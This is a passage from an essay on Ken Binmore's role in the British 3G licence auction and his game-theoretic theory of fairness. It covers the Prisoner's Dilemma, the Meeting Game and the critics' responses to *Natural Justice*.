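Shortly before the auction, Vodafone set out to buy the German company Mannesmann, which had just bought Orange. Vodafone promised to sell Orange, but German law prevented it from doing so in time, so two of the main bidders would have the same owner. The government asked the team at short notice whether this would cause the licences to go to the wrong companies. Binmore and Klemperer call this the most stressful event of the design process. The team's calculations and computer simulations suggested that the effect would be negligible, and the government let both companies bid under rules against sharing information.

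Thirteen companies took part in the auction. Bidding opened on 6 March 2000 with a total of about £500 million. Nobody withdrew until round 94, when the cheapest licence passed £2 billion, and then five companies left in quick succession. The auction ended on 27 April after 150 rounds. It raised £22.4774 billion, about £1 billion more than the £21.47 billion given in the transcript of Binmore's interview.

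Binmore says the finance ministry expected £3 billion, the top of the official range of £1 billion to £3 billion in January 2000. Rothschild, the bank that made the estimate, told the auditors it had built its model to compare licence conditions, not as a forecast. Binmore was sure the auction would raise much more than £3 billion but had no idea how much more, and "pretended all the time" not to be surprised.

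The National Audit Office thought the auction was well designed but attributed the high prices mainly to demand. Britain was the first large European country to offer 3G licences, and telecom shares were at an all-time peak.

Demand was only one of the causes. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, reports that European countries raised from 20 euros per head in Switzerland to 650 in Britain for licences of similar value. The Dutch government used a similar auction in July 2000 to sell five licences, but the country already had five operators. Only one independent newcomer took part, and the sale raised about $2.5 billion instead of the $8.5 billion the government had forecast. A fall in confidence can hardly explain the shortfall, because Germany raised more in total than Britain a month later. Klemperer had predicted the Dutch failure in print. The British team had seen how much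 the number of licences would matter, though it owed its fifth licence to the engineers.

Binmore and Klemperer also admit to mistakes. The deposit rose to only £100 million, so that was all a company would have lost by walking away from a £4 billion bid. They had wanted deposits to keep rising with the bids, but gave way. They also wanted more rounds per day, because bad news during the auction could have led a winner to default. Technology shares did fall sharply in that time, but all the winners paid.

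### Did the licences harm the industry?

As telecom companies ran into trouble, people began to blame the auction. Newsweek described Binmore as "ruthless, poker-playing", a phrase the bookseller Alibris still repeats in its biography, *Ken Binmore*. Public Finance's *Whitehalls telecoms auction endorsed by NAO* (2001) reported that critics argued the companies had paid so much for the licences that they would have no money left to develop services. Others expected customers to pay for the licences through higher prices.

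Economists reply that the fee is a sunk cost, one that a company cannot recover whatever it does next. Suppose an operator would earn £900 million a year by charging customers £20 a month, and £800 million by charging £25. A licence fee of £4 billion reduces its profit by the same amount in both cases, so £20 is still the better price. Binmore and Klemperer argue that if the government refunded the fees with interest in 2010, shareholders would be richer, but the companies would have no reason to cut their prices. By contrast, a charge on each call would make every call more expensive to provide, which was one reason the team recommended a single payment.

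The argument works less well for investment. A company that has spent its cash has to borrow, and lenders may refuse. Binmore and Klemperer accept that this is possible but doubt that many highly profitable projects would go unfunded. Bidders told the National Audit Office that the fees had made it significantly harder to raise money. The debts of the main European mobile groups roughly doubled or tripled in 2000, only partly because of licences. BT owed £27.9 billion by March 2001, about a third of it for licences in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands.

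By October 2001 every winner except BT had announced how it would pay for its new network, and the auditors found "no strong evidence" of harm to the wider economy. But the companies had not yet launched their services, so the auditors could not check what customers would pay. Vodafone and Hutchison told the auditors that the high price was a reason to build faster. Binmore and Klemperer cite similar remarks to defend the auction, but these are hard to reconcile with the argument about sunk costs, because a company that ignores the fee when it sets its prices should also ignore it when it decides how fast to build.

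The evidence on whether the companies paid too much is mixed. Newcomers pushed up the prices, and they could have dropped out without losing an existing business. A few months after the auction, Hutchison sold part of its stake in licence A at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion, well above the £4.4 billion TIW had bid. But BT and Vodafone later said they had overpaid, and by late 2001 the operators' shares had fallen back to their 1998 levels. The National Audit Office expected shareholders to bear most of the loss if the companies' plans proved too optimistic.

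In 2013 the government's auction of fourth-generation licences raised only £2.4 billion, according to the National Audit Office. *NAO Praises Smooth Ofcom Auction of 4G Mobile Broadband Spectrum* (2013), an article on the trade website ISPreview, still called the 3G auction "notoriously over-inflated". The two auctions differed in frequencies and number of competitors, so comparing their totals does not directly measure overpayment. There is much stronger evidence that the companies were too optimistic in 2000 than that the auction crippled them.

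### Honours and later posts

The auction brought Binmore a lot of consulting work. He set up a company, at first to earn money for ELSE and supplement the pay of its younger economists, and later partly for himself. He then worked on 3G auctions in Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Israel and Hong Kong.

The government made him a CBE in the 2001 New Year Honours, largely for the British auction. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a foreign honorary member in 2002, and the Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory lists him as a fellow from 2013. He is also a fellow of the British Academy and the Econometric Society, but those election dates are unconfirmed.

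Binmore is now an emeritus professor at UCL. He has also been a visiting professor of economics at Bristol, where he became an honorary research fellow in philosophy in 2007. He later held a visiting post in the LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method.

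## Rawls, Kant, Hume and a theory of fairness

In Binmore's 1993 experiment, groups that had settled on different divisions of the money tended to think their own division was fair. By then he had been working for almost ten years on a theory of why people think this way. In the preface to *Natural Justice* (2005), he traces the theory to a talk he gave in Canada in 1984.

Binmore recalls in *Economists in Particular Desperately Need to Learn from Philosophy* that the organisers of a conference on social choice invited him at very short notice. He decided to apply Rubinstein's bargaining model to the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of the "original position". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks us to imagine people agreeing on the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their own place in it will be. Binmore did not think his paper was very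 good. After the talk Rawls, a tall, thin man, stood up, introduced himself and said it was a pleasure to meet him.

Rawls encouraged Binmore to write a book. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same imagined negotiation to defend utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total wellbeing. Binmore thinks Rawls was glad to have a mathematician on his side. But Binmore could not see how to compare one person's gains with another's, and economists told him it was impossible. He wrote to Rawls to say he was giving up. Rawls replied in several handwritten letters that he didn't know the answer either but that Binmore should persist.

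Binmore eventually found a method in Harsanyi's work. The book became two volumes, *Playing Fair* (1994) and *Just Playing* (1998). *Natural Justice* is a shorter account of the same theory.

Rawls and Harsanyi both defended the original position with arguments from Immanuel Kant. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. At Michigan, Binmore took Kant's books out of the library one by one to look for a proof of it, and decided there wasn't one. The closest he found was in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, and he says people laugh when he tells them the argument. Philosophers who disagreed referred him to the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He still credits Kant with originality and honesty.

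Karl Popper, who taught philosophy at the LSE until 1969, had helped make Binmore willing to doubt famous thinkers. Popper had attacked Plato, Hegel and Marx in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

Someone then told Binmore that his ideas resembled those of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Binmore borrowed Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* from the library and found "basically the same ideas" in it. Hume had explained cooperation by reciprocity, in which people help those who will help them in return. Hume was also useful as an authority, since people who would ignore an idea from Binmore might listen if it came from Hume.

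Binmore concluded from this that only hypothetical imperatives, those of the form "if you want this, do that", make sense. Lahno (2006), in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, replies that Hume's own theory of promising leaves room for categorical imperatives. A scientist can explain why people treat promises as binding regardless of what they want, without denying that they do.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

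Kant's principle is close to a question that Binmore's mother used to ask when he misbehaved: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he remembers silently going over his objections as she said it. The obvious objection is that one child's behaviour does not change everybody else's, and Binmore's case against cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on a similar point.

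Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) uses this version, in which "dove" means cooperating and "hawk" means defecting. Adam's payoff comes first in each pair.

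| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Adam plays hawk | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Eve plays dove, Adam gets 3 from hawk and 2 from dove. If she plays hawk, he gets 1 from hawk and 0 from dove. Hawk is better for him in both cases, and the same is true for Eve, so the only Nash equilibrium gives them 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both played dove. A promise to play dove does not help unless someone will enforce it. Kindness does not help either, because the payoffs already include any concern the players have for each other. If Adam would hate to cheat Eve, his payoff from playing hawk against her dove is lower than 3, and they are playing a different game.

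In 1983 the American computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating in a single play, and called this "superrationality". He reasoned that if Adam and Eve are equally rational and face the same problem, they will reach the same answer. They can then get only 2 each or 1 each, so both should play dove.

Binmore regards arguments of this kind as fallacies. Two rational players do choose alike in this game, but they both choose hawk, because each does better with it whatever the other does. If Adam switched to dove, Eve would have no reason to switch with him. But if Adam believes Eve will match his choice with probability q, whichever choice he makes, he expects 2q from dove and q + 3(1 − q) from hawk, so dove is better if q is more than three quarters. Hofstadter's argument therefore works for two copies of one computer program, which cannot choose differently, but is much weaker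 for two people who merely think alike. When Hofstadter invited twenty acquaintances to play a version of the game, only six cooperated.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued instead that people do better if they are disposed to cooperate with other cooperators, provided they can tell who is who. Suppose Eve has this disposition. If Adam has it too, and they recognise each other, he gets 2. If he intends to cheat, she sees through him with probability p and plays hawk, which leaves him with 1; otherwise he gets 3. His average payoff from cheating is therefore 3 − 2p, which is less than 2 if Eve catches him more than half the time.

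Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls this the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and says that anyone can read about successful deceit in the newspapers. Given the figures above, such examples are not enough to refute Gauthier, who can allow that many cheats succeed. In his other 2006 paper, Binmore makes a better objection by asking why evolution would preserve such a signal, when someone who could imitate the honest and then cheat would do best of all. This objection does not apply to artificial agents that can read each other's source code, a case Andrew Critch analysed in 2019.

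Newcomb's problem raises the same issue for one person. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a being called Omega offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if Omega has predicted that you will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Omega has been right all 100 times so far. Binmore's reasoning about the Prisoner's Dilemma points towards taking both boxes, since Omega has already filled them and your choice cannot change what is inside. A one-boxer replies that Omega made the prediction by working out how you decide. *Newcomb's Problem* turns this reply into a rule that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your own decision procedure, on which both Omega's prediction and your action depend. People who follow this rule take one box and get the $1 million.

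### Many ways to cooperate

Binmore considers the single game a misleading model of social life because people usually meet again, so he does not think they are doomed to play hawk. Suppose Adam and Eve play indefinitely, with a discount factor d for each round, as in Rubinstein's model. Each plays dove until the other plays hawk, then plays hawk forever. Cooperation is worth 2/(1 − d) to each player. A player who cheats gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + d/(1 − d). Neither player gains by cheating if d is at least 1/2.

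Other arrangements are stable too. Adam could always play dove while Eve plays hawk in every fourth round. He would then average 1.5 and she 2.25. Both do better than the 1 they would get from constant conflict, so if they are patient enough, neither will risk a breakdown by departing from the pattern. The folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s, generalises this to nearly any outcome that both players prefer to conflict. Each can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. For Binmore, the important question is therefore which kind of cooperation people will choose.

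The usual proof requires that the players never know which round is the last. If they know, they will both play hawk in it, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, examines what this means for Binmore, since human lives are finite. He begins with a 1950 experiment in which Flood and Dresher had two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. Both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. Flood thought this counted against Nash's theory. Nash replied that the players were really playing one long game, and that 100 rounds were too many for them to reason back through.

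Theorists have since shown that players can cooperate in a long but finite game if they cannot handle complicated strategies, are content with a payoff close to the best, or suspect each other of being irrational. Skyrms thinks that limited reasoning suits Binmore's theory fairly well. But if cooperation depends on what people believe about one another, a society choosing an equilibrium has to choose those beliefs, which is more like picking an ideology than agreeing on what is fair.

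### Fairness as a way of choosing

Binmore believes that fairness evolved for cases where people have to settle on one equilibrium quickly and no leader chooses for them. Guests at a polite dinner party, for example, seldom discuss how to share a scarce dish. Each takes a fair share, and the host does not need to intervene. The guests behave as if they had bargained in Rawls's original position, although they do not calculate what that bargain would be. He thinks philosophers find the original position attractive because it resembles something they already do every day.

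Binmore traces its origin to food sharing. In a British Academy lecture, Binmore (2007) used the example of vampire bats, which share blood as insurance because they die if they fail to find any for several nights in a row. An animal that shares food this way does not know whether it will be lucky or unlucky tomorrow. Binmore argues that it was a small step from there for our ancestors to imagine being someone else in the group. They began within the family, where biologists expect animals to care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share (an eighth for a full cousin), and later extended the habit to strangers by treating them as kin.

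As evidence, Binmore points to hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari, Greenland, Australia and Brazil, who all shared food, especially meat, and tolerated no bosses. He compares fairness to language, arguing that all humans inherit the same basic structure but each culture fills it in differently.

Culture supplies the standard for comparing different people's gains. The problem of how to compare them nearly made Binmore give up in the 1980s. Adam's payoffs compare only his own outcomes, so they don't show whether he gains more than Eve. Binmore makes that comparison with "empathetic preferences", which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Someone who knows that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples might prefer being Eve with a fig leaf to being Adam with an apple. If the same person regards 3 extra points for Adam as equal to 2 extra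 points for Eve, Binmore expresses this exchange rate as two "social indices", 3 for Adam and 2 for Eve. He assumes that people from the same culture use similar rates, because they learned them from one another.

### The Meeting Game

In *Natural Justice*, Binmore illustrates the theory with a game in which Adam and Eve choose one of ten places to meet. If they fail to agree, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2.

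| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product of gains | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 504 | 52 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 576 | 54 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 600 | 56 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 576 | 58 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 52 |

If they bargain face to face, they should choose place 7, where the product of their gains is largest. Now suppose they bargain behind the veil of ignorance, with equal social indices. Each has an even chance of turning out to be Adam or Eve, and so expects half the sum of the payoffs. This is largest at place 8, where it is 29. Players who have to keep their agreement will therefore choose place 8, which is Harsanyi's utilitarian answer.

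But nothing forces them to keep it. When the veil lifts, whoever turns out to be Eve gains 16 while Adam gains 36, so she would like to draw again for the roles. Place 6 gives them equal gains, so neither has a reason to ask for another draw. Binmore concludes that fairness is utilitarian where someone can enforce agreements and egalitarian where nobody can. Our ancestors had no courts or police, so he expects the egalitarian kind.

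Rawls would choose Place 6 too, because it gives the most to whoever gains least. He reached this choice by rejecting the standard theory of decisions under risk and by assuming a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions. Binmore keeps the standard theory and calls the duty wishful thinking.

The result changes if the social indices are unequal. The egalitarian rule then requires that

(Adam's gain) ÷ (Adam's index) = (Eve's gain) ÷ (Eve's index).

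With indices of 3 and 2, the rule picks place 7, where the gains are 30 and 20. Psychologists have proposed the same formula, with "worth" in place of the index, to describe how people in experiments share a surplus. This supports Binmore less than he suggests, because worth can mean status, effort or need, and the formula fits almost any division unless researchers specify how to measure worth.

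Binmore predicts that if a society's circumstances stay the same, the indices, which reflect people's views of one another's worth, will shift until the fair outcome matches the one people would reach by bargaining. In the Meeting Game, the indices would move from equality to 3 and 2, and the fair place would move from 6 to 7. Fairness can therefore favour Eve only until people's views reflect Adam's stronger position.

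### The critics of 2006

Two journals, *Analyse & Kritik* and *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, published symposia on *Natural Justice* in 2006. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objected to the folk theorem because a group of several players may not return to one of its equilibria after a disturbance. He also argued that people are less self-interested than Binmore supposes, and that evolution gave us a liking for reciprocity itself, so we return favours and punish cheats even when we gain nothing by it.

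In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore replies that no single strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could pass Gintis's test of stability. He and Samuelson had argued that a population drifts among strategies that earn the same payoffs. This is a fair reply about Gintis's definition, but drift can undermine cooperation. When everyone cooperates, people who would never punish a cheat do as well as those who would, and if people who never punish become common, a cheat can prosper.

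The two sides also read the experiments differently. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger had the Orma, an East African people, play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Her assistants at once called it the "harambee game", after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as a school. Villagers enforce contributions to a real harambee, but the Orma contributed generously in the game even though nobody could punish those who did not. Binmore concludes that they were following a rule suited to village life. He adds that in Western experiments on such games, about 90 per cent of people contribute nothing once they have had practice.

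Ernst Fehr and colleagues had reported that workers in a laboratory market put in more effort for employers who paid them well. Binmore looked at the data from the final rounds, when workers had nothing more to gain from a good reputation, and found that they made the least possible effort in 16 cases out of 26. He also built a model in which each player has a one in eight chance of being someone who always reciprocates, which is enough for everyone else to imitate them until the game is nearly over. Even so, ten of the 26 workers did more than they had to at the end. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, so he and Gintis disagree mainly about how large and durable these sacrifices are.

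Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argued that if hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough to enforce cooperation, a sense of justice would have given them no further advantage. Binmore agrees that watching took little effort in small groups, but it can only sustain an equilibrium. People also need a way to choose one, and he thinks fairness served this purpose before they had the language to negotiate. This answers the objection if fairness is that old, which is hard to establish.

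Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Psychology of Justice*, pointed out that Binmore's theory explains how people judge the division of resources, but not how moral judgments depend on who did something, how and why. When someone has died, for example, we want to know whether another person killed them on purpose. The Meeting Game does not represent these factors.

Binmore wrote that if Gintis and Seabright were right, he would have to rewrite "substantial chunks" of the book, but its main message would survive. The claim that morality evolved would survive, but the argument for an egalitarian kind of fairness is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that people will break any agreement that nobody enforces.

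### Fairness as a guide to policy

Binmore wants people to use the original position for large reforms as well as everyday disputes. He describes his politics as "whiggish", by which he means classical liberal, and favours regulated markets over free markets and central command. He says conservatives liked his individualist assumptions, but many ignored his conclusions.

Ślepowroński (2025), in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, accepts the evolutionary story for the sake of argument and asks whether it supports egalitarian policies. He thinks it may count against them. Binmore often warns against drawing lessons for a whole society from small, close-knit groups, yet he traces our sense of fairness to such groups. Their members lived on food that lasted a few days, so a rule of equal sharing that suited them may work badly for people who farm, save and invest.

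Ślepowroński also complains that Binmore never compares fairness with other ways of coordinating, such as prices, hierarchies and imitation of successful people. Ślepowroński would keep fairness for local matters and leave larger ones to markets and governments. Binmore does recognise some alternatives, though. He says that bargaining often replaces fairness in modern commerce, and he designed an auction to allocate the 3G licences. He recommends fairness for large problems in which direct negotiation seems hopeless, but he does not show that it would work better than a vote or a court.

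The social indices are a more serious difficulty for an egalitarian. Rawls designed the veil to keep power and status out of the negotiation, and Binmore's indices bring them back. By his own account, an outcome counts as fair in the long run if it matches what the parties could have got by bargaining. The philosopher Cyril Hédoin adds that people who learn this may stop trusting their sense of what is fair. Binmore answers that nobody has a higher authority to appeal to. Reformers, he says, want the society they want because of their upbringing and culture, and they succeed if enough people close to power agree with them.

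### Small worlds and the later books

In *Rational Decisions* (2009) Binmore turned to the theory of choice that underlies game theory. In Bayesian decision theory, people give every possibility a probability, revise the probabilities as evidence comes in, and choose the action with the best average payoff. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its standard form in 1954, thought it suitable only for "small worlds", in which people can consider in advance everything they might learn. A poker game is a small world. Binmore argues that economists wrongly apply the theory to large worlds, such as finance and scientific discovery, where things can happen that people never imagined. For some of these cases he proposes using a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

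The distinction matters to Binmore's disagreement with Rawls, who would not let people behind the veil assign probabilities to the places they might hold. Assigning equal probabilities is reasonable for two people deciding where to meet, but harder to justify for people choosing the institutions of a whole society.

Binmore returned to general philosophy in his eighties. In *Crooked Thinking or Straight Talk?* (2020) he defends a scientific philosophy in the tradition of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, and in *Imaginary Philosophical Dialogues* (2021) he invents conversations between thinkers from different eras.
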